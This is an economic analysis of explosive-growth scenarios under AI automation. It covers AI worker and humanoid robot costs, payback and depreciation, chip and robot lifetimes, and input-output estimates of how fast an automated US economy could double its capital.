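AI research is an unusually favorable case because most of its experiments run on computers. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues studied science more broadly in *AI in Science* (2026), using 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If that means doing 40 hours of work in 33, they could do about 21% more.

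Many of them nevertheless reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made it easier to produce ideas and analyze data, but physical experiments and checking results had not kept up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

The fixed-input example would predict a growing backlog. More copies of an AI system that proposes hypotheses would add little in a field whose laboratories are already full, even if every hypothesis were new. More laboratories would help, and so would robots that could run them. A longer list of hypotheses can still help, because scientists have more to choose from and can test the most promising ones first. But the survey records what scientists said about their work, not how many discoveries they made, so it can't show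 how much AI has sped up science overall.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar imbalance in more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. In the accompanying survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and the most common reason they gave was that it would complete research tasks faster. That would shorten the backlog only if those tasks included the experiments. Everyone in the sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more optimistic than most scientists.

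## Market data: what AI workers and robots cost, how long they last and what they produce

Whatever an extra AI worker adds to output, someone has to pay to build it and eventually to replace it. Suppose a worker costs c, lasts T years and produces output worth v a year after running costs. If owners reinvest a share s of that output, before depreciation, the number of workers grows at this continuous rate:

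growth = s × v/c − 1/T

This is the AK formula again, with v/c as the yearly output of a dollar of capital and 1/T as depreciation. At a gross reinvestment rate of 50%, a stock of workers that each cost $100,000, last five years and produce $200,000 a year would grow at a rate of 80% a year and double in about ten months.

A worker's payback time is c/v, or six months in this example. The stock grows only if the payback time is shorter than s × T, which is two and a half years here. A short life matters little for workers that pay for themselves in weeks, but it can stop growth if payback takes years. The cost should include the buildings and equipment each worker needs, which simple payback calculations usually leave out.

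### Computing power for one worker

In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. Erdil and Besiroglu use this figure to estimate that the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000. The worker would need about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, and each dollar of AI hardware provides about 2 × 10^18.

Binder starts with a server that has eight AI chips, costs $275,000 and performs 30 × 10^15 operations a second. The building, cooling, power and networking bring the total to about $425,000. A person works roughly 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes 23% of the computing capacity of a brain running nonstop. One server therefore replaces about 130 workers, at about $3,300 each.

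| | Erdil and Besiroglu | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| What the cost covers | Hardware | Hardware and data center |
| Cost of 10^15 operations a second | $15,000 | $14,200 |
| Computing hours per worker each year | 8,760 | 2,000 |
| Cost per worker | $15,000 | $3,300 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from working hours. Binder's hardware is cheaper per operation, but the cost of the data center offsets that. His treatment of hours better fits Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which is the cost of a system that does as much work as one person. With 2,000 hours, their figure would be about $3,400, and under their condition, 30% growth would require reinvesting 7% of output instead of 20%, before depreciation.

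Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second matters far more than this fourfold gap. Across that range, Erdil and Besiroglu's worker could cost from $150 to $1.5 million, and Binder's from $33 to $330,000. At the top, both would cost more than $150,000, the most a worker could cost for growth to reach 30% in Erdil and Besiroglu's model with owners reinvesting everything. At the bottom, computing power would be so cheap that other equipment would make up almost the whole cost of an extra worker.

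If chip prices keep falling, an overrun would delay explosive growth but not rule it out. Prices that halve every 2.5 years fall a hundredfold in about 17 years. Programs rarely run at a chip's full rated speed, and at 40% of that speed Binder's AI worker would cost $8,200. But Binder regards Carlsmith's figure as a loose upper limit, because specialized AI systems already do many tasks with less computing than a brain would use.

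### What AI work costs now

These estimates describe hardware that could do a person's job if the software were good enough. Renting out the same hardware today earns far less than that work would be worth. Binder estimates that his server brings in about $140,000 a year, with each chip rented at $2.50 an hour for 80% of the hours. If the server replaced 130 people who each cost $70,000 a year, its work would be worth $9.1 million a year, or 65 times as much.

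Part of that gap exists because current systems can't do all the work of 130 people. Competition between cloud companies could also keep rents close to cost even when customers gain much more from the chips. Rents are therefore a rough lower limit on the value of AI work.

The gap greatly affects how long a server takes to pay for itself. Binder puts this at about a week for a server that replaces workers, though at $70,000 a worker it comes to 17 days. At today's rent, the $425,000 takes three years to recover, or about five and a half if running costs take 45% of revenue, as Binder assumes. When payback takes five years, the owner's profit depends on how long the chips last, which hardly matters when payback takes days.

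Prices per task vary widely too. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, compares eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with eight closed ones. After adjusting for capability, it finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the price of a comparable closed model. A closed model's listed price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the computing behind it. Ornn estimates that running an open-weight model on rented chips in constant use costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens.

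Those rates allow a comparison between real agents and the brain-based estimates. At $140,000 a year for 130 workers, Binder's server costs about 54 cents for each hour of human work it replaces, enough to buy roughly 1.5 to 4.5 million output tokens. An agent that can do an hour of a person's work within that budget costs no more than Binder's hypothetical worker. Even 1.5 million tokens is about a million words, far more than anyone writes in an hour, so agents can probably do many tasks within the budget. The comparison makes agents look somewhat cheaper than they are, because rented chips are seldom busy all the time and agents often need to read much more than they write.

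Failed attempts and human checking can easily cost more than the tokens. Suppose an attempt costs $5 in computing, half of attempts succeed, and a person spends $30 worth of time checking each attempt. A completed task takes two attempts on average, so it costs $70, of which $10 is computing. Cutting the price of computing by 90% would lower the total to $61. For work that people still have to check, greater reliability would save much more than cheaper computing.

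### Robot prices and sales

Physical work also requires a robot body. Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, charged an average of 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) for a humanoid robot in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. In the first nine months of 2025, the average was 167,600 yuan (about $24,000), according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

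The 2023 average covers very few machines. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, more than 5,500 of them in 2025. The average price also falls when buyers choose smaller models, so it can't show how much cheaper any given robot became. 胡's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026) reports that prices of some makers' models were still falling in October 2026.

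These robots cost much less to make than to buy. In its prospectus, Unitree (2026) reported a gross margin of 59% for the first nine months of 2025. That margin covers all its products. If it also applied to humanoids, the average one cost about 68,000 yuan to make, or less than $10,000. The company's margin fell to 50.6% by the third quarter of 2026, according to ifeng's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Research spending, which gross margin excludes, was 19% of revenue that quarter.

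Even Unitree's selling price is below the $30,000 that Binder uses for a robot body, but Binder assumes the robot can do a person's job. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) found that customers mainly used Unitree's robots for commercial shows and research, and that the robots were not yet widely used in production. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said industrial use was at the pilot stage. Humanoids therefore have a market price, but there is not yet a reliable figure for what one produces in a factory.

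Counts of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two:

| Who counted | Coverage | Robots shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body | China | Over 40,000 |

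IDC's count comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), and Zhang's comes from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects the other three. The counts may differ partly because of how humanoid robots are defined. Unitree, for example, excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total. IDC ranked another Chinese maker, AgiBot, first with more than 8,600 robots.

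By IDC's count, shipments rose 432% in a year, doubling about every five months. That doubling time is as short as some of the payback times below, but a new industry can grow this quickly by drawing parts and workers from much larger ones. If each of Zhang's 40,000 robots could do the work of four people, they would add the equivalent of about 0.1% of the US workforce.

Tesla's figures are mostly targets. In October 2026 the company started early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said reaching this rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least another year. He expected to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Before then, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots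 to practice tasks and generate training data.

Tesla did not disclose how many Optimus robots it was making, how many orders it had or what it had earned from sales. Its long-term goal is for a second line in Texas to make ten million a year. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reported that an Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so production can rise only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. The price below $20,000 that Binder cites is also a Tesla target for eventual mass production.

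### Payback on one robot, and on the factory behind it

Binder's $30,000 robot works almost around the clock, doing work worth $30 an hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about $260,000, so the robot pays for itself in about six weeks.

Forethought calculates nearly the same output in a different way. US manual laborers earn about $40,000 a year, and a robot could work three times as many hours. If AI directed it as well as the best workers direct themselves, it would also be twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its output would be worth $240,000 a year. But Forethought assumes a price of $100,000, so the robot would pay for itself in five months. At that price, Binder's robot would pay for itself in about four and a half months.

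Electricity barely affects either result. A robot that draws one kilowatt uses less than $1,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Computing power, which Binder counts separately, matters more. By his figures, a robot that runs nonstop needs about $14,200 of computing power, which lengthens the six weeks to nearly nine.

Both calculations value a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common. If an extra worker's contribution fell to 6% of its original value, as in the earlier example with ten times the workers and an elasticity of one-half, a robot that pays for itself in six weeks at today's wages would take almost two years to do so.

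Payback time would equal doubling time only if owners could spend everything their robots earned on more robots at the current price. Forethought gives two reasons why they couldn't, at least not that fast. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a company spreads that cost over ten years, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. If the robot population doubled every year, owners would need new factories just as often and would have to pay for them within the year.

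Forethought therefore multiplies the factory's share of the price by ten years divided by the doubling time. This factor is 10 for a one-year doubling and 5 for a two-year doubling. With a $100,000 robot that earns $240,000 a year, the correction gives these results:

| Factory costs as a share of the robot's price | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
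| 50% | 19 months |
| 100% | 24 months |

Even a modest share more than doubles the original five months. At two years, though, the robots could cover the cost even if the entire price went to factories.

The other problem is that doubling in five months would require building complex factories within weeks, when they now take one or two years. Companies would have to pay much more to build that fast, if they could do it at all. Correcting for both problems brings Forethought's estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year or less, because using AI instead of human engineers and managers could halve the cost of a robot.

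The factory correction is more convincing than the halving in the last step, which rests on a guess about how much of a robot's cost goes to human thinking. The correction follows from how companies set prices, but it covers only the factory that assembles the robots. Mines, power plants and parts makers would have to expand too, so estimating doubling times for the whole economy requires national accounts.

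### How long AI chips last

Cloud companies have to estimate the useful life of their servers in order to spread the purchase price over several years of accounts.

| Company | Useful life in its accounts | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | Cut from 6 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Raised to 5.5 in January 2025 (earlier range: 4 to 5 years) |
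| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised the upper limit from 4 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 3 or 4 in the early 2020s |

Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for its computing equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the change to faster progress in technology, especially AI, and reports that it added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Hudson Labs. Microsoft kept its range of useful lives the same through its 2026 fiscal year, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. All these useful lives apply to ordinary servers and network equipment as well as AI chips.

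Critics think the companies are overstating their profits. *The Useful Life Question* reports the investor Michael Burry's claim that five of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimates that Oracle's reported earnings for 2028 will be 27% too high and Meta's 21% too high. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument. The steel mills and railroads of earlier investment booms lasted more than 40 years, but an AI chip may stop earning enough to justify its cost well before the end of the five or six years over which the companies depreciate it.

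The chips seem to last longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) traces a widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year to a training run at Meta. Chip and memory faults interrupted that run 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips, but a restart fixes most memory errors. At a US research center, staff replaced only 0.36% of one chip model and 0.82% of a newer one each year. Those rates are based on six replacements, so the true rates could easily be twice as high, though that would still be low.

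Google and Microsoft have withdrawn older chip models from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, while the chips still worked. Zeoli uses this as a guide to how long chips physically last, but some of them entered service well after launch, so their working lives were shorter. The cloud company CoreWeave provides stronger evidence. It has signed contracts that run into 2029 for chips from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Customers wouldn't commit to these chips if they expected them to be useless before the contracts ended.

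theCUBE Research suggests five years as a compromise. It expects older chips to move to less demanding work, but also expects faster releases from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to shorten their lives somewhat. Zeoli adds that a chip earns most of its income early, which equal yearly depreciation doesn't reflect. Both sides could then be partly right: a chip might run for eight years and still lose most of its market value in three.

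### Wear and obsolescence

Wear reduces the work a machine can do, whereas obsolescence reduces what its owner can charge for that work. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 and the price of a given level of performance halves every 2.5 years. After five years, a new chip with the same performance costs $2,500, so the old one has lost three-quarters of its value, even if it still performs as many operations and supplies as much artificial labor as on its first day.

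When the growth equation counts workers, depreciation should include only the workers that stop working. When it counts dollars of capital, depreciation should also include the value old chips lose through obsolescence, but each new dollar then buys more labor than the last. Subtracting that loss without counting the lower price of new chips understates growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's cost condition holds hardware prices constant, so its depreciation rate should include only wear. The 30% annual rate associated with a three-year chip life now looks too high. A six-year life implies 17%, and the replacement data suggest an even lower rate.

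If electricity is scarce, an owner may still scrap a working chip so that a newer one can do more with the same power. That lowers the number of chips but raises the amount of work they do. Data center buildings can outlast several generations of chips. Microsoft now expects its data centers and offices to last 25 years instead of 15, according to CFO Dive.

Investors still have to recover a chip's purchase price from what customers will pay, and rapid progress lowers that amount. If investors expect chips to lose value faster than they can recover the price, they will build fewer, even though each chip might work for another five years.

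### How long robots last

Wear is the greater concern for robots. Lambert reported that Musk's list of unsolved problems with Optimus included making sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. This was a requirement, not a measured lifetime, but it suggests that humanoids may be far from lasting the years that payback calculations assume. A robot with a payback time of six weeks would not recover its cost if it lasted only a month.

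Hands are the hardest part. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and unlike skin, they can't heal. Tesla's engineers also have doubts about the reliability of its custom gears. Replaceable parts would help. If a pair of hands cost $6,000 and lasted three months, replacing them would cost $24,000 a year, compared with the $260,000 a year that Binder's robot produces.

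Working around the clock also wears out a robot sooner. Joints good for 10,000 hours would last five years on a person's work schedule but only 14 months in constant use. The robot would do the same total work either way, but constant use would still speed up growth because owners could reinvest the income earlier.

### Growth with two-year and six-year lives

The table gives continuous growth rates and doubling times for an economy with a capital-output ratio of 1 that reinvests half its output, so each year it builds new capital equal to 50% of its stock. Its AI workers last either two years or six, and the rest of its capital depreciates by 5% a year.

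| AI workers as a share of capital | Two-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% (never doubles) | 33% (2.1 years) |
| 70% | 13% (5.1 years) | 37% (1.9 years) |
| 20% | 36% (1.9 years) | 43% (1.6 years) |
| 4% | 43% (1.6 years) | 45% (1.6 years) |

A longer life for AI workers makes a large difference only if they account for much of the capital stock. The 70% row shows the mix that maximizes growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The 4% row is close to the mix for a $15,000 AI worker with as much other equipment as an American worker has today. If AI workers need close to that much equipment, the life of factories and power plants will matter far more than the life of chips.

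The formula also assumes that the same fraction of workers fails each year, regardless of age. If every worker lasted exactly six years, growth in the top row would be 47% instead of 33%, because few workers in a fast-growing stock are old enough to fail. If every worker lasted exactly two years, there would still be no growth, because each would earn just enough to pay for its replacement.

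## National accounts: how fast an automated economy could reproduce its capital

National accounts are the official statistics on what an economy produces, buys and owns. Researchers can use them to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could double all its capital, from mines and power plants to robot factories.

### A quick estimate from manufacturing

Forethought compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If a $1 billion factory turns out $1 billion of new equipment a year, it makes its own value in a year. If it turns out half as much, it takes two years. In 2022, US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its output minus everything it bought from other industries. Dividing capital by value added gives about two years. (Forethought prints both amounts as billions, but they must be trillions, since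 the US private sector's buildings and equipment are worth about $27 trillion in all.)

That division leaves out two effects that nearly cancel. New equipment would start making more equipment before the two years were up, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. Equipment also wears out, and 10% depreciation would lengthen it again, to 1.8 years.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Construction delays would lengthen it, as would the cost of robots to replace human workers, whose labor makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories could shorten it by running day and night, and Forethought thinks that better management by AI might cut it by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is a year or less. The two-year figure comes from official data, but most of the improvement comes from AI management, and the size of that gain is a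 guess.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson gives a much faster figure. He writes that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, so an economy with artificial workers could double every month or so. He offers no data for this. To double in a month, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $8.30 of new capital a year after depreciation, and to double in three months, about $2.80. US manufacturing produces 48 cents a year per dollar of capital, before depreciation. A single workshop could appear to double as fast as Hanson suggests if its owner counted only its machines as capital and bought everything else, but a whole economy would also have to produce what the workshop buys.

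Hanson has another reason to expect monthly doubling. He estimates that the shift from foraging to farming shortened the economy's doubling time about 250-fold, and the shift from farming to industry about 65-fold. A similar change from today's 15 years would bring it to between three weeks and three months. This extrapolates from very few cases and doesn't help establish how quickly factories can reproduce. His 2001 model, with falling computer prices, gave a doubling time of 18 months.

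Forethought's shortcut, like its payback estimate, leaves out the extra capital that suppliers of ore, electricity and buildings would need. Counting that capital requires data on what every industry buys.

### Input-output tables

The economist Wassily Leontief began to compile such data in the 1930s. Christ's *A Review of Input-Output Analysis* describes an input-output table as having one row and one column for each sector of the economy. Each entry gives the amount or value of goods and services that went from one sector to another over a stated period. *Input-Output Economics*, published in Scientific American in 1951, presented the method to general readers as a way to show both a whole economy and its detailed structure.

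Each column lists the inputs one industry bought. The aluminum column includes the electricity, ore and machining that smelters bought, and the aircraft column includes the aluminum that went into planes. Dividing each entry by the industry's total output gives the amount of that input used per dollar of output.

The table only records one year's transactions. To predict from it, economists have to assume that the recipes stay roughly the same when output changes. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm for a war with the Soviet Union. An automated economy would also have to expand heavy industry quickly.

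The Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles these tables from surveys of businesses that the US Census Bureau conducts every five years. The latest detailed set covers 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and structures that each industry owns. These companion tables are essential for estimating growth because a furnace, unlike ore, isn't used up in making steel, and a second mill needs its own furnace before it can produce anything.

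### The fastest growth a set of methods allows

Suppose an economy has only two industries, materials and machines, and free robots do all the work. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and the two industries have these requirements:

| For each $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | None | $0.50 |
| Machines in place | $2 | $1 |

The economy starts with $100 of machines and puts half in each industry. The $50 of machines in the materials industry produce $25 of materials a year, exactly what the machine industry needs to produce $50 of new machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes $10, leaving $40 to add to the stock. Both industries can therefore grow at a rate of 40% a year and double in 1.7 years.

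Every other division of the machines gives slower growth. With $80 in materials and $20 in machine building, the economy makes only $20 of new machines, has $10 left after replacement and wastes most of its materials.

Now suppose that each $1 of materials requires $4 of machines. A machine builder still produces 50 cents of value added per dollar of its own capital, so a calculation like Forethought's would still give 40%. But supplying the materials now takes twice as much capital, so the maximum rate falls to 23%.

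With many industries, there is one equation for each product:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

If every industry grows at the same rate g and people consume nothing, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D gives the capital that wears out in a year, and B gives the capital that must be in place. Solving the equations gives the maximum self-reproduction rate, g*, and the size each industry must have to sustain it. Economists also call g* the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

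Measuring everything in dollars does not bias g*. If steel cost twice as much, every industry's steel bill would double, but making a dollar's worth of steel would take only half as much of everything else. The two changes cancel. The mix of industries matters far more. Economists care about the fastest-growing mix because, by the turnpike theorem, a planner who wants the largest possible output in the distant future should move to that mix early and stay there most of the time.

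### Applying the method to the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates g* for the US economy. He uses the 398 sectors that appear in the 2017 tables as both a product and an industry, and includes each sector's equipment, structures and depreciation. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2% to 4%. Private buildings and equipment total about $27 trillion, and Binder adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities because private industry also depends on them.

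If labor were free and plants ran as they do now, g* would be 0.61 a year. This continuous rate is equivalent to 84% annual growth and is well above the 0.26 threshold for explosive growth. The economy would double in 1.1 years.

Replacing people costs money, so Binder adds two sectors, robots and computing. For every dollar of yearly wages that an industry pays for physical work, it has to own about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies. Every dollar of yearly wages, whether for physical work or not, also requires about 5 cents' worth of data center capital, which computing companies own and rent out. These amounts come from the robot and server prices in the previous section. The robots' parts come from the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical industries, and robot factories need as much capital as car factories. Including these costs lowers g* only slightly, to 0.56.

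Running plants for longer raises it again. In the two-industry example, running every machine twice as many hours would halve the capital needed for each dollar of output and raise g* from 40% to 90%. Growth more than doubles because the example assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however much they run. Binder makes the same assumption and tests four levels of use, based mainly on surveys of manufacturers:

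| Maximum growth rate per year | Current use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| And costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| And construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

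Emergency use means round-the-clock operation, as in a wartime mobilization, with the usual stops for maintenance and tool changes. The last column is for operation without stops. Binder expects robots to fall somewhere between the two. This seems reasonable, since they could service machines faster than human crews but would still have to let equipment cool.

If wear rose in proportion to use, g* would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency column and 0.09 lower in the last column. On the other hand, official depreciation includes some obsolescence, which would not occur with the fixed technology Binder assumes.

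All these rates assume that owners reinvest everything left after depreciation. Consumption would lower them, perhaps by half.

### Robots and computing at ten times the cost

In the fastest-growing economy, robots would make up 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%. Construction would make up 19.5%, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Most of the capital would therefore go into construction and machinery, which factories, mines and power plants already need, so adding robots and computing has little effect at the prices Binder assumes.

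Those prices may be too low, so Binder also multiplies both by ten. At current use, g* drops from 0.56 to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. At emergency use, g* drops from 0.79 to 0.46, giving a doubling time of 1.5 years. In a later summary, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That seems inconsistent with a fall of about 40%, although growth would still be explosive if owners reinvested everything.

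Computing could even cost a hundred times the central estimate, if matching the human brain takes as much computation as the top of Carlsmith's range. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages would then take nearly $5 of data center capital. In a reply to a commenter, Binder (posting as djbinder) accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects the problem to be short-lived because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

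### Ore, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles every year or so would soon have to mine poorer ore. Copper is the most important case among the bulk metals. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and halving it means processing twice as much rock for the same output. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital for each ton of copper.

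Beyond that point the cost might jump. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it from ordinary rock could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and transformers would be somewhat bulkier. Iron, which the growing economy would use in much larger quantities, is so plentiful that mining costs per ton would rise by at most 40% in an economy ten times as large. Binder calculates that poorer ores would lower g* by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

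Oil is a harder limit. People have already extracted about half of the oil recoverable with current technology, leaving some 1,500 billion barrels. Binder estimates that building a second capital stock the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what the economy would burn in the meantime. An economy five times as large would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

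An all-electric economy could avoid these limits, but it would need more capital. With costs projected for 2030 and plants at emergency use, Binder finds the following maximum rates before construction delays:

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same mix with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
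| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Binder's headline figure of 0.59 includes a smaller adjustment for energy. To account for poorer ores and a new power grid, Binder doubles the capital that mining requires, which lowers g* only from 0.79 to 0.70. Using the solar figure instead, with the same construction delays, would lower the final rate to roughly 0.40 and bring the doubling time to 1.7 years. Even that rate may be too high, because the calculation leaves out transmission lines and backup power. Binder acknowledges in a later summary that doubling times would be closer to two years than one.

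The economy would soon have to change its energy supply, because at a growth rate of 0.59 a year it would grow tenfold in less than four years. Total demand for oil would rise more slowly at first, since the fastest-growing industries start out small, but the fossil-fuel figures would still apply only to a brief opening period.

### Time spent building

A new machine adds nothing to output until it is delivered and installed. In the two-industry example, a half-year delay before new machines start work would lower g* from 40% to 34%. If machines ran twice as many hours, the same delay would lower g* from 90% to 65%, a larger proportional loss, as in the AK model.

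Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average wait is about half the construction time, because some materials arrive near the end, so six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so a year is achievable for a large plant, at least when the builder has permits and a site.

Even a much longer wait would not end rapid growth by itself. With waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment, g* at emergency use is still 0.46 before the extra cost of mining. A two-year wait for structures would correspond to construction projects of about four years.

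### Results for other countries

The United States could be unusual, so Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly high-income countries. The rates for Ireland and the United Kingdom were implausibly high. Multinational companies record profits in Ireland that they earn with capital elsewhere, and the British capital data appear to contain errors. In the other 16 countries, g* averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.39 in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (one year).

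These data divide each economy into only 45 sectors. For the United States they give a rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, because a broad sector mixes industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. Finer data would probably raise the other countries' rates too.

The agreement shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of US accounting. It shows little more than that, because all of these countries use similar machinery and methods. The sample also leaves out China, which manufactures more than any of them.

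### Production without offices or durable machines

The calculations so far assume that every industry keeps using its 2017 recipe. Firms chose those recipes when labor was expensive and borrowing was cheap, but in an automated economy the reverse would be true. Elsewhere in the same series, Binder estimates that if firms adapted, using only current or past technology, g* would rise to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

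The gains below start from a rate of 0.68, which assumes emergency use, the fastest construction times that builders have demonstrated and no waiting for permits. This rate is higher than the 0.59 above because it leaves out the extra cost of mining.

| Production methods | Maximum growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 |
| 2017 methods without offices and other provision for people | 0.88 |
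| The same with better management, shorter-lived capital and more labor | 1.28 to 1.41 |
| Best methods from 1947 to 2017, with the most reliable comparisons and no provision for people | 1.12 |
| Best methods from 1947 to 2017, with all comparisons, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69 to 1.84 |

The most dependable gain comes from dropping things only people need. A mining company with no human staff would not buy lunches, run a payroll department or rent an office. The largest savings come from office and commercial buildings. Binder also takes 10% off the cost of vehicles, which would no longer need cabs, and of industrial buildings, which would no longer need bathrooms or parking.

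Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap, because much of it reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. Part of the improvement would also be labor savings, which matter little once labor is cheap.

Shorter-lived equipment could contribute more. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 30 years, and another does the same work but costs $70 and lasts 10. If investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, covering interest and replacement takes about $6.40 a year for the durable machine and $8.90 for the flimsy one. If they can earn 70%, the annual costs are $70 and $49, so the flimsy machine is cheaper. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so what the durable machine produces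 near the end of its life adds very little to its value at purchase.

It is much less certain how far engineers could take this. For each type of equipment, Binder had the AI model Claude judge which parts could be cheaper, and no measurements support the resulting limits. Some capital leaves little room for savings. A foundation, for example, has to carry the weight of the building however soon the owner plans to replace it. Most of the estimated gain comes from buildings and other structures, so Claude's judgments about them matter more than those about computers or other short-lived equipment.

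### Why 1947 methods reproduce faster

If labor is free, the US economy's maximum reproduction rate, g*, was more than twice as high with the methods of 1947 as with those of 2017. The rate depends on output per dollar of capital, which fell over that period even though output per worker rose enormously. Firms achieved much of the rise in output per worker by giving each worker more machinery, which increased the capital needed for each unit of output.

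Binder compares a steel mill that employed 50 workers in 1947 with one that employs five today but has far more machinery. Suppose the older mill has $10 million of capital and the modern one $20 million, and both make the same amount of steel. With wages of $70,000 per worker and a 10% yearly charge for interest and depreciation, labor and capital cost $4.5 million a year in the old mill and $2.4 million in the new one. Binder estimates that artificial workers would cost about 8% of today's wages. At that labor cost, if capital had to earn 70% a year on top of depreciation, the old mill would cost $7.8 million a year and the new one $15 million.

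One way to estimate the effect is to let every industry replace machinery with labor in a standard production function. At the elasticity Binder favors, half of all industries cut the ordinary capital they use per unit of output by more than half. He warns against taking the result too seriously, because economists measured the elasticity from small differences in wages, while here labor becomes more than 90% cheaper.

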